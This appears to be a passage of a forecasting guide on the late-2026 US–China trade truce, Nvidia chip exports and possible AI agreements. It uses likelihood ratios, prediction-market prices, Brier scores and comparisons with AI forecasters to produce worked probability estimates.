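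Purchases cost money, but often less than the headline figure, because airlines pay for most of an aircraft only when it arrives and may have needed it anyway. A Chinese state company agreed to buy 300 Boeing aircraft during Trump's visit to Beijing in November 2017, but the two countries were in a trade war eight months later.

Conversely, poor deliveries can make a truce look closer to collapse than it is. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that US imports of certain Chinese rare-earth compounds and metals averaged 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, down 75% from 76.8 tonnes before China's restrictions of April 2025. The governments extended the truce despite this drop.

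Company guidance is mainly evidence about chip deliveries. Nvidia's cautious August forecast left out Chinese data-centre revenue, but the quarter that followed included $2.4 billion of licensed sales. Companies can also change their minds quickly. In November, Nvidia's chairman said the board "does not intend" to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, but the board reinstated him days later (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Filings about past sales are more reliable than statements of intent, because executives face legal penalties for misreporting revenue.

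Bessent and He meet often, so a meeting is only a mildly good sign, and a cancellation would be a much stronger bad one. Their talks were a useful guide in October 2025. Trump had said he saw no reason to meet Xi, but Bessent and He met in Kuala Lumpur about two weeks later, and the Busan truce followed within days.

Early reports of what happened in the talks are less reliable. Bessent, He and Greer began talks in New York on 20 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The next day the Financial Times reported that the two sides had failed to agree on extending the truce, according to a headline that the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва listed beside its own article, *Скотт Бессент заявил о договорённости США и Китая продлить торговое перемирие*. Bessent announced the extension two days after that.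 The report may well have been accurate when it appeared, since the negotiators could have reached agreement afterwards.

A video call on 6 November followed a similar pattern. China objected to US trade measures, and US officials pressed Beijing on its earlier pledges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Keep Official Trade Channel Open Amid Disputes* (2026). Three days later China published its notices extending the truce.

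China's Commerce Ministry objects to so many things that its statements are easy to overread. *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026), published by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, appears beside a list of recent ministry statements that includes a July response to US measures on forced labour. The governments extended the truce two months later. But after the Affiliates Rule in 2025, the ministry promised "necessary measures", and sweeping controls followed. Similar language has preceded both outcomes, so a statement is more informative if it names a measure, gives a date or sets a condition.

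Splits between US agencies are a better indicator of changes to chip rules than of whether the truce will hold. The dispute between Bessent and Lutnick became public just before the chip curbs of 16 November and was a reasonable sign that they were coming. According to IANS, The New York Times reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Greer and much of the National Security Council staff also wanted broader limits. According to the same report, supporters of the curbs feared that Trump would bargain them away with Xi that week, but he did not.

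Leaders' remarks come last because they are easy to make and reverse. In October 2025, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff less than three weeks before a truce. On 16 September 2026, *Top US and China trade officials hold talks* (Rao, 2026) contrasted the conciliatory rhetoric of recent weeks with a "harsher" reality. A remark should get a higher ratio when it commits the speaker to a specific act, as Trump's announcement about the H200 did.

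### November 2026, day by day

The events of November are an example of how the method works on confusing news. The truce estimate starts at the 80% base rate and the chip estimate at an illustrative 30%. The ratios are again judgements.

| Date | New evidence | Truce ratio | Truce estimate | Chip ratio | Chip estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Starting point | – | 80% | – | 30% |
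| 12 November | Huang resigns from Nvidia | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 26% |
| 16 November | New US chip curbs | 0.6 | 71% | 0.8 | 22% |
| 17 November | Beijing protests; Nvidia reports its halt in shipments | 0.95 | 70% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 19 November | Shenzhen summit | 1.3 | 75% | 1.1 | 13% |
| 23 November | Huang returns; still no Chinese countermeasures | 1.2 | 78% | 1.4 | 17% |
| 24 November | China extends its minerals pause | 1.7 | 86% | 1 | 17% |

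Jensen Huang's departure as NVIDIA's chief executive would not be evidence about the truce. It would be moderately bad news for chip access, because he has lobbied effectively for sales to China. The ratio would be only 0.8, because the tighter limit on deliveries is Beijing's reluctance to admit the chips, which Huang does not control.

On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, BIS released its rule on rented compute. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting minerals. If that is right, the rule broke the American side of the bargain. A forecaster should have lowered her estimate for the truce, but not drastically, because the rule did not reinstate any suspended measure and the governments had met their November deadline in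 2025 even after the Affiliates Rule.

The rule did not change the licensing policy for H200 sales to China, so its direct effect on deliveries was small. It did show that officials who wanted tighter controls could now overcome Lutnick. But Chinese companies that lost rented compute would have more reason to press Beijing to allow imports. The ratio of 0.8 is based on the assumption that the officials' influence mattered more than pressure from these companies.

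On 17 November, China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both protested the curbs. The Commerce Ministry said they "deviate from the important consensus" of the two leaders (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It threatened countermeasures only if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", and did not name any. Beijing would almost certainly have protested whether or not it meant to keep the truce, so the protests should barely have changed the estimate. Nvidia's halt in Hopper shipments that day mattered more for chip access and cut the odds by half.

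**19 November.** China Money Network reports that Xi gave Trump a rare airport welcome, with a cheek-to-cheek hug, the evening before their talks. The warmth deserves a ratio of about 1.05. The fact that the summit took place at all is more informative and gets a ratio of 1.25, since Xi could have shortened it or received Trump coolly three days after the new curbs. The combined ratio is 1.05 × 1.25, or about 1.3.

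The initial official summaries gave no start date for the planned tariff cuts, so the summit was stronger evidence for another short extension than for a larger deal. Trump also appeared to distinguish the most advanced chips from weaker ones that the US could keep selling, but this hint deserves very little weight.

On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, a day after Trump called for it. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "I believe my intervention was very important." *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that administration officials had planned Huang's return over the weekend and offered the company assurances. Trump's intervention was better evidence of his views than a friendly remark, because he took a political risk for a man whom several congressional committees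 were investigating.

Reversing the damage from the resignation would take a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. The table's ratio is slightly higher, at 1.4, because Trump had now shown that he would protect the best-known advocate of chip sales. It is not higher still because Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export-control compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), and because his support for Huang did not oblige Beijing to let in any chips. The truce estimate rose that day because a week had passed without Chinese countermeasures, not because of the reinstatement.

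On 24 November, China's Commerce Ministry extended its minerals pause for two months from 28 November, Xinhua reports. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737-8 jets, the largest Boeing order from a Chinese airline since 2017. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, told The Straits Times that China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early to send Trump a message. The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection. The notice came three days before the suspension expired, while the 9 November notices came one day before, so its timing is a weak clue.

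The extension should raise the estimate only a little, because a forecaster should already have expected it. Suppose Beijing had a 95% chance of extending the minerals pause if the truce was going to survive January, and a 56% chance if it was not, since a two-month pause committed Beijing to little and it might have wanted to keep its options open. The extension was then 0.95 ÷ 0.56 = 1.7 times as likely if the truce was going to survive, which raises the estimate from 78% to 86%. A lapse would have been more surprising and would have changed the estimate more. It would have been only 0.05 ÷ 0.44 = 0.11 times as likely if the truce was going to survive, so the estimate would have fallen to 29%.

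The notice did not make chip deliveries more likely. Beijing kept minerals flowing without promising to admit more H200s, and Washington made no public concession on chips in return. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times, but told The Straits Times that China still had "many options" for acting later.

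Over the two weeks, the odds of an extended truce rose by about half, while the odds of large chip deliveries fell by about half. A forecaster who kept a single estimate of how well US–China relations were going would have missed this.

Anyone who picks these ratios in December already knows that Beijing did not retaliate in November, which makes the exercise look neater than it was. The final estimate also remains untested until the January deadline. The results depend heavily on a few choices. If the 16 November curbs had a ratio of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the truce estimate would end at 75%, below where it started. The fairest way to use the method is to write down ratios for the next few likely events before they happen.

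### Mistakes that November invited

It would have been easy to count the curbs several times. The rule appeared on 16 November, two ministries condemned it on the 17th, and news reports about rising tension followed all week. A forecaster who gave the rule a ratio of 0.6 and then gave each ministry's protest another 0.6 would have cut her estimate from 80% to 46%:

4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.86, and 0.86 ÷ 1.86 = 46%

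Once the rule was out, protests were almost certain whether or not an extension was coming, so they add little evidence beyond the rule itself. Good news can also be double-counted. Beijing may have approved the minerals notice and the Boeing order as parts of one decision to keep relations calm, so they count as one indicator in the table.

Escalation just before a summit is also easy to misread as a collapse. A government that wants a better deal has a reason to impose something it can later trade away. In autumn 2025, the Affiliates Rule and China's rare-earth controls were both announced in the month or so before the Busan summit, where the two governments suspended them. Suppose new restrictions precede 40% of the deadlines that end in an extension and 60% of those that end in failure. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, which lowers an 80% estimate of an extension to 73%.

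The curbs of 16 November may not have been a bid for leverage, though. They followed the Megaspeed scandal and a struggle inside the administration, and Trump did not trade them away in Shenzhen. According to China Money Network, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told reporters that officials in Beijing attributed the curbs to divisions in the administration. That belief would also help the truce by giving Beijing a reason to work with Trump instead of punishing him. Whichever explanation is right, an immediate collapse is less likely than the headlines suggested.

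Forecasters tend to update on announcements and overlook periods without news. The sooner an event would normally have happened, the more its absence should change the estimate. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed September's truce extension on the 28th, five days after Bessent announced it, CNA reports. A few days without confirmation from Beijing are therefore weak evidence against a deal.

China has usually acted faster than that when it intended major retaliation. It banned gallium exports the day after the US controls of December 2024 and responded to the Affiliates Rule in ten days. Suppose a forecaster on 16 November 2026 put the chance of major Chinese countermeasures at 30%, and the chance that they would appear within a week, if they were coming, at 60%. A week without countermeasures then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, and her estimate falls to 15%. She should lower it gradually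 over the week, or she will attribute the whole drop to whatever good news arrives on the seventh day.

A lack of announcements also matters, because most of the suspended measures return on 10 January if the governments publish nothing. Before then, the most useful indicator of this kind is the lack of a public commitment to extend the truce. The governments announced their last three extensions or replacements one day, 11 days and about seven weeks before the deadline. Two of the three came at least ten days ahead, which under Laplace's rule gives a 60% chance of an announcement by 31 December if an extension is coming. Assuming that an announcement would be very unlikely without an extension to follow, reaching the end of December without one is about 0.4 times as likely if an extension is coming as if it is not. An 86% estimate that the truce will be extended should then fall to about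 71%.

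## Using prediction markets, forecasting platforms and AI forecasters

A forecaster can check her own estimate against other people's. Polymarket is a betting exchange like Kalshi, Manifold works the same way with play money, and Metaculus collects probabilities without betting. AI systems now produce forecasts too. Any of these may reflect information she has missed, but questions about chips and AI agreements often attract few participants, and their wording rarely matches the question she wants to answer.

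### From a price to a probability

A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 90% therefore expects to profit by buying at any price below 90 cents. As people trade, the price moves towards a compromise between their beliefs, weighted by how much money each person is willing to risk. A price of 80 cents therefore means a probability of roughly 80%.

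A prediction market's prices imply a range of probabilities rather than a single one. On 27 May 2026, the highest bid for Kalshi's contract on H200 deliveries to mainland China was 80 cents and the lowest offer was 86 cents, according to Octagon AI. Kalshi's standard fee in dollars per contract is 0.07 × price × (1 − price), or about a cent here. A buyer at 86 cents could expect a profit only if the chance of delivery was above 86.8%. Someone betting against delivery would pay 20 cents plus the fee, and could expect a profit only if the chance was below 78.9%. Traders whose estimates lay between those figures had no reason to trade at those prices. The midpoint of the bid and offer, 83%, is a better summary than the last trade, at 80 cents.

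Prices for distant, unlikely events tend to be too high, because betting against them ties up money for years. Suppose a contract on a US–China compute treaty by the end of 2029 trades at 5 cents, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 1%. She can bet against the treaty for 95 cents and expects to get back 99 cents three years later. That is a return of about 1.4% a year before fees, less than many savings accounts pay. She has little reason to bet, so the price can stay at five times her estimate. Some exchanges pay interest on open bets, which reduces the problem.

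Thin trading is the biggest source of distortion in chip-related prediction markets. If only a few hundred dollars are at stake, well-informed people have little reason to correct a wrong price. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes a further risk, that governments, advocacy groups or large traders may bet to shape public perceptions of an event, even at a loss. Manipulating a thin market is cheap, and a headline about its price may not mention how little money moved it.

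The main figure on Metaculus is the median forecast. One extreme forecast barely affects it, but a few newcomers can shift it when there are only 20 forecasters. Forecasts also go stale when people stop following a question. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight to limit this, which helps only if some people keep updating theirs.

### The jump of 19 May

Octagon AI recorded a jump in the H200 contract's price from 7% to 79% on 19 May 2026, although there had been no public report of a delivery. A week later the open interest, the value of contracts traders still held, was only about $1,300. ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* shows a price of 65% on 3 June, with $161 traded in the previous 24 hours. This confirms that the price was high after 19 May, but not that it rose in a single day.

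News does not explain the timing of the jump. One passage on Octagon AI's machine-written page attributes it to US approval of ten Chinese buyers, but another reports finding no news that directly explains it. Reuters had reported the approvals five days before the jump, and Beijing was still blocking the purchases. Some traders may have mistaken approval for delivery, but they would have been reacting five days late.

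A buyer could also have had private information. Nvidia's first licensed shipments probably took place between mid-May and mid-July, so people in the supply chain may have known by 19 May that shipments were planned. Kalshi bars trading on such information, and there is no evidence that anyone did so.

A third possibility is that someone read the rules carefully. A single chip, licensed or not, was enough for a Yes, and more than seven months remained, so 7% looks much too low regardless of Beijing's view of large imports. Some of the pessimism also rested on weak evidence. One trader switched to No at about 8% because Nvidia's revenue guidance was cautious.

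The size of the jump needs no special explanation in such a small market. If sellers had offered 1,000 contracts at prices spread evenly from 7 to 79 cents, one person could have bought them all for about $430 and moved the price by 72 points.

The contract's outcome depended on where the chips were. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that H200 shipments to China had begun, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But the "very small quantity" he described covered the mainland and Hong Kong together, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026), so his testimony was probably not enough under Kalshi's rules. The rules require confirmation from only one approved source, and an August Financial Times report, carried by Deccan Chronicle, appears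 to provide it. Yes is therefore the likely result, though Kalshi's final ruling remains unconfirmed.

A Yes resolution would not show that the buyers of 19 May had inside knowledge. Suppose a forecaster initially put the chance that they had it at 20%, and thought a delivery was 95% likely if they did and 60% likely if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.6, so a delivery would raise her estimate only to about 28%. The best guess is that a small purchase caused the sudden jump, and that the price stayed fairly high because the contract was easy to satisfy. A forecaster who saw the jump in May should have reread the rules, then moved her forecast only modestly towards the price.

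### Similar questions, different answers

Many of the gaps between published estimates are due to differences in question wording. Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* tracks a Polymarket contract on whether the US will announce such relief by 22 May 2026. Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* covers sales of Nvidia's best chips. Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* resolves to Yes if Washington lifts its controls on current high-performance chips, or if major organisations from both countries announce a joint frontier language model.

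Other questions concern agreements. Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* lists a related question on a deal to limit frontier AI, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes two on treaties. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) resolves yes only if the two governments commit to a common technical test of AI safety.

| Event | Platform and date of estimate | Participants | Estimate |
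|---|---|---|---|
| At least one H200 reaches mainland China before 2027 | Kalshi, 3 June 2026 | Not given; about $5,300 traded in total | 65% |
| US announces relief from AI export controls by 22 May 2026 | Polymarket, 18 May 2026 | 385 by the close | 10% |
| Nvidia resumes selling its top chips to China by 1 April 2027 | Manifold, May 2026 | 33 | 24% |
| US lifts controls on current AI chips, or a joint frontier model, in 2026 | Manifold, May 2026 | 18 | 16% |
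| US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| Both countries party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI, 2030 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 22 | 16% |
| Both countries sign such a treaty before 2030 | Metaculus, October 2025 | 26 | 26% |
| Joint commitment to a shared AI safety test by the end of 2027 | Manifold, May 2026 | 0 | 25% |

All of these estimates predate the chip curbs of November 2026, so they are more useful as examples than as current forecasts. None covers the truce's January deadline.

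Polymarket's 10% and Kalshi's 79% a day later could both have been reasonable. Kalshi's contract allowed until the end of the year for a delivery, which needed no new announcement because Washington had already cleared the buyers. The Polymarket contract had only four days left, and its price had fallen to about 0.1 cents by the close, according to Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades.

Even the recorded prices can be wrong. Orrery listed eight one-hour drops of 58 to 67 percentage points in the Polymarket contract's price within two days, but no net change over the week. The drops more likely came from a nearly empty order book or faulty data than from traders repeatedly changing their minds.

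Most of the gap between the two Manifold chip questions comes from their different deadlines. A 16% chance over the seven and a half months from mid-May to the end of 2026 would become 22% by 1 April 2027 if the monthly chance stayed the same, which is close to the 24% for sales of top chips. The creator of the top-chip question wrote, "I wish I had made a more precise operationalization", and leaned towards counting only Nvidia's best chip or one very close to it. On that reading, H200 sales would not count. If the defence bill becomes law without a waiver, Blackwell sales by April will be illegal, and the 24% will be badly out of date.

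It also makes sense that the estimate for signing a treaty is higher than the one for becoming a party to it, because countries usually sign before they ratify. Both exceed the 9% for an agreement to limit frontier AI, partly because a treaty that only monitors AI would count in the treaty questions. The small number of forecasters may also explain much of the gap. The estimate for signing before 2030 was 35% in January 2025, with 19 forecasters (Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*), and 26% in October, with seven more. New evidence may have caused the fall, or the newcomers may have been more sceptical.

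The 9% estimate comes from the most forecasters and can be used as a rough check on the chance of a compute cap. If that 9% is spread evenly from June 2026 to the end of 2028, the chance between 6 December 2026 and 30 June 2027 is about 2%. A binding, verified cap is much harder to achieve than an unspecified limit, so the earlier estimate of well below 1% is compatible with this figure. The 25% for a shared safety test deserves no weight because nobody had traded on it. An automated forecast on the same page gave 7%.

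### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures accuracy by squaring the difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a confident wrong one scores 1. To compare forecasters, one averages their scores over the same questions.

Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024) was about whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for American or allied AI chips before 2027. Its 29 forecasters finished with a median of 50%, and the question resolved Yes. The median's Brier score was (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, the same as an uninformed guess of 50%. The forecasters disagreed substantially. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 22%, which would have scored 0.61, to 75%, which would have scored 0.06. Metaculus also scores the group's forecasts over the life of the question, and by that measure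 the group did slightly worse than a constant 50%.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 80% and reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she reports 100% instead, it rises to 0.20.

Scores are of little use for judging a forecast of a single event, and when events are rare, it takes many cases to separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose a type of agreement has a true chance of 1% each time. Someone who always says 5% has an expected score only 0.0016 worse than someone who always says 1%, although her estimate is five times the true chance. That gap would need roughly a hundred independent cases to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for telling a difference from luck. The US and China have held only about ten rounds of talks since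 2018.

### How accurate are people and AI systems?

The best historical evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to forecast several hundred geopolitical events. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and put the most accurate 2% into teams of "superforecasters". Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that it beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second.

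The project also tested markets against polls. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to bet in a market or state probabilities in a poll, covering 261 events over two seasons. Market prices beat a simple average of the polls. But polls of teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for underconfidence. The polls' advantage was largest in the early months of long questions. That favours a good Metaculus crowd, though not a group of 20 occasional visitors, over a thin market for events a year or more away.

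AI systems had come close to the best human forecasters by late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI models on events that have not yet happened, so they cannot have memorised the answers. In October 2025, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Because the human forecasts dated from 2024, the comparison depends heavily on the difficulty adjustment.

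*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a specialised system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, did better than the standard models and matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. It combines news searches, several separate AI forecasts and a statistical correction. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price. However, the average of its forecasts and the price was more accurate than the price alone, which suggests that the system used information that traders had missed.

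Live contests have produced similar results. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in Metaculus's summer 2025 cup and fourth in the autumn cup. Models have improved a great deal since then, so in December 2026 a forecaster can reasonably treat a well-built AI system as comparable to a skilled human on ordinary questions that resolve within a few months.

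The January truce deadline is that kind of question, with a near date, a published outcome and a few precedents. Chip deliveries are harder to forecast because Beijing often gives guidance in private, where neither humans nor AI systems can see it. A forecaster's accuracy record is almost no help for a compute cap, because someone with an excellent average score on elections, prices and military clashes may never have forecast a comparable treaty.

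An AI system can still help forecast rare events by reading the criteria carefully. The automated forecast on Manifold distinguished a vague safety statement from a commitment to a named test, and lowered its estimate for the stricter event. Octagon AI's model gave the H200 contract 71%, which would score 0.08 if it resolved Yes. But its page also called deliveries "increasingly unlikely", so a reader would not know whether to trust the number or the reasoning. It helps to give a system the exact rules and official documents, run it several times without showing it a market price, and check any fact that would change the answer.

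### Averaging in odds

Averages usually beat most of the individual forecasts that go into them, because some of the errors cancel out. For small probabilities, it is better to average the odds than the probabilities. The steps are to turn each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root for n forecasts, and turn the result back into a probability:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

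Suppose three people put the chance of a joint text on chips at 2%, 10% and 40%. Their odds are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667, and the cube root of the product is 0.115, which converts to a combined estimate of 0.115 ÷ 1.115 = 10%. A plain average gives 17% because the 40% dominates it. The difference between 2% and 10% has little effect on that average, although it is more than fivefold in odds.

The choice between averaging odds and averaging probabilities matters less in the middle of the scale. Kalshi's midpoint of 83% and Octagon AI's 71% combine to 78% using the geometric mean of the odds and 77% using a plain average of the probabilities. With the odds method, a single forecast of exactly 0% would make the combined forecast 0% regardless of the others, so nobody should enter 0% or 100%.

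Some researchers then push the average further from 50%, because if several people independently reach 80% from different evidence, someone with all their evidence would be more confident than any of them. Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of this adjustment in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), using forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 people. Their method beat several common ways of averaging. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, turns 80% into 89% and the 10% above into about 4%.

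That adjustment is risky for the US–China talks because most forecasters read the same few leaks and official notices, so a plain average in odds is safer. Forecasts that copy one another should count once, and an AI estimate that already uses Kalshi's price should not count as independent of that price. The forecasts must also concern the same event and deadline. Averaging the 9% for an agreement to limit AI with the 65% for the delivery of a single chip would not give the probability of either event.

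## A worked forecast from December 2026

These four forecasts use only information that was public on 6 December 2026. The defence bill's text, released two days later, provides a first test of the updating rules.

| Question | Estimate | Range | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The truce is still in force on 11 January 2027 | 80% | 71–87% | How much the new US chip curbs weigh on Beijing's decision |
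| B. By the end of 2027, the US permits the sale to China of a chip stronger than the H200 | 6% | 3–9% | Whether the ban in the defence bill becomes law |
| C. By the end of 2027, both governments publish a text that relaxes AI chip controls | 3% | 1–6% | Whether Washington will bargain over these controls at all |
| D. By the end of 2030, they adopt a binding, verified limit on compute or AI training | 3% | 1–5% | Whether a crisis makes both governments want a limit |

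Each range shows how far the estimate moves when one input at a time takes the lowest or highest value that seems plausible. If several inputs are wrong in the same direction, the true value could lie outside the range.

### A: the truce in January

A comes true if the Affiliates Rule and the Chinese mineral controls that are due back on 10 January are both still suspended on 11 January or have been withdrawn for good. This is judged from official notices, with the same seven-day grace period as before. An extension of any length counts, although a one-week extension would fail the 30-day test for an "extended truce".

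The forecast starts from the 80% base rate for truce deadlines, or odds of 4 to 1. Three likelihood ratios, all of them judgements, adjust these odds.

- **1.5 for the events of November.** The day-by-day ratios for 16 to 24 November multiply to about this figure. Beijing protested against the rule on rented compute but still hosted Trump and extended its minerals pause. Letting the pause lapse would have been an easy way to retaliate without announcing new restrictions, as The Straits Times points out.
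- **0.8 for the chip measures in Congress.** They will probably become law shortly before the truce expires, which gives Beijing a fresh grievance at a bad time.
- **0.9 for silence.** Neither government has promised another extension. Bessent announced the last one about seven weeks ahead, but the current term is only two months long and the presidents have yet to meet in Florida, so silence this early means little.

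The calculation is:

4 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 4.3, or about 81%

This treats the signals as independent, which they are not. The summit (1.3), the week without countermeasures (1.2) and the minerals notice (1.7) multiply to 2.7, but all three may come from a single decision in Beijing to keep relations calm. Together they deserve perhaps 2. The bad news overlaps as well. The Megaspeed scandal gave momentum to both the rule on rented compute (0.6) and the measures in Congress (0.8), so a joint ratio of 0.55 is fairer than their product of 0.48. The Chinese ministries' near-certain protests drop out. With the ratio for silence unchanged, the result is:

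4 × 2 × 0.55 × 0.9 = 4.0, or 80%

The good and bad news roughly cancel, so the estimate ends where it began. It is lower than the 86% from the November ratios alone because of the overlap, the bill's progress and the lack of an announcement.

The 0.55 is the least certain number. If Beijing treats the chip curbs as a separate dispute, the ratio should be nearer 0.9 and the estimate rises to 87%. If it is saving its retaliation for the truce deadline, 0.35 would be fairer and the estimate falls to 72%. There is some evidence that Beijing is treating the curbs separately. Lutnick told Trump on 5 November that curbs "will start a trade war with China", according to Caputo and Curi, but three weeks after the rule there was no sign of one. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, said China's response would depend on the harm to its companies. Data centres that already rent to those companies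 have until 17 February to get licences, so much of the harm would come after the truce deadline.

The base rate matters almost as much. If the three past deadlines overlap so much that they support a base rate of only 71%, the same ratios give 71% again. A has no market price to check the forecast against.

### B: a chip stronger than the H200

B needs rewording before anyone assigns it a probability. The January rule also opened case-by-case review for AMD's MI325X, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). AMD rates that chip at about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 20,900 (1,307 × 16), against 15,840 for the H200, and it also has more memory bandwidth. On a literal reading, then, Washington was already willing to license a chip stronger than the H200 eleven months ago.

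B therefore requires a chip with a total processing performance of at least 21,000, the threshold in the AI Overwatch Act. It is met if, after 6 December, BIS either licenses such a chip for a buyer in mainland China or publishes a policy that no longer presumes refusal. A written decision not to enforce the controls also counts. Licensing a Blackwell chip cut down to just below the threshold does not count, however the press describes it.

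Almost everything depends on the defence bill, so the estimate splits on it:

P(B) = P(ban) × P(B given ban) + P(no ban) × P(B given no ban)

"Ban" here means one that is law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, and has no broad presidential waiver. An 18-month ban would cover the question's whole period. Three conditions must be met for such a ban to happen.

1. The final text has to include the ban: 90%. Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act at this stage in 2025. But Tim Scott's approval on 3 December removed the last known obstacle, and it was the first time he had signalled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Nvidia's resistance also seems weaker. At the hearing that day, Senator Banks said the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and that Huang now claimed to be for it, Faisal reports.
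2. The bill has to become law in time: 95%. Defence bills reliably pass, though a late veto could run out the clock.
3. The law must not contain a broad waiver: 90%. The published drafts had none, but Congress often gives presidents one in the end.

Together these give 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 77%.

With a ban in force, B still seems to have about a 2% chance, because Trump could order officials not to enforce the ban. He did this for about a year with the law Congress passed requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business by January 2025 or lose access to the US market. The chance is low because Congress is watching Nvidia far more closely than it watched TikTok.

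If there is no ban, past relaxations provide a starting estimate. BIS has clearly relaxed its chip policy once in the 19 months since Geneva. At that rate, the chance of at least one more relaxation by the end of 2027, nearly 13 months away, is 49%. Perhaps two in five of those would allow chips more powerful than the H200, so the chance of a relaxation that goes that far is 20%.

The two-in-five figure is a guess, with arguments on both sides. Blackwell will be about three years old by the end of 2027, while the H200 was under two when Trump agreed to let China have it. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which leaves room to sell China an older generation. But Lutnick was the only senior official at the 5 November meeting who opposed tighter curbs, by Caputo and Curi's account, and his position is weak.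 The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he fails to testify on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The new Democratic majorities could also pass a ban later in 2027.

The result is:

P(B) = 0.77 × 0.02 + 0.23 × 0.20 = 0.015 + 0.046 = 6%

If the chance of a ban is 60%, P(B) rises to 9%, and if it is 92%, P(B) falls to 3%. Changing P(B given no ban) to 10% or 30% changes P(B) to 4% or 8%, respectively. Once a ban is law, neither input matters, and the estimate is just P(B given a ban), which is 2%.

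In May, Manifold traders gave a 24% chance that Nvidia would resume selling its top chips to China by April 2027. The formula gives 20% if the chance of a ban is set to zero, so the defence bill accounts for most of the gap between the two forecasts. The remaining four percentage points are hard to interpret, because the market was thin and its question ends nine months earlier, which should lower its probability.

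### C: a published text on chips

C requires a joint text that commits Washington to a specific relaxation of its controls on AI chips or rented compute. Another suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not count. If it did, an ordinary extension of the truce could satisfy C, and the estimate would have to be many times higher.

None of the ten rounds of talks since 2018 produced such a text, on the strict reading. With no successes to count, the answer depends mostly on what the forecaster believed before she looked. Suppose there are four more rounds by the end of 2027. Laplace's rule gives:

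1 − (11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × 14/15) = 4/15 = 27%

A sceptic might start from 2% per round instead of Laplace's 50%, and give that estimate as much weight as ten past rounds. After ten failures, her estimate is 0.2 ÷ 20 = 1% per round, or about 4% over four rounds. Laplace's starting point gives 27% from the same record, so the record alone cannot determine which forecast is right.

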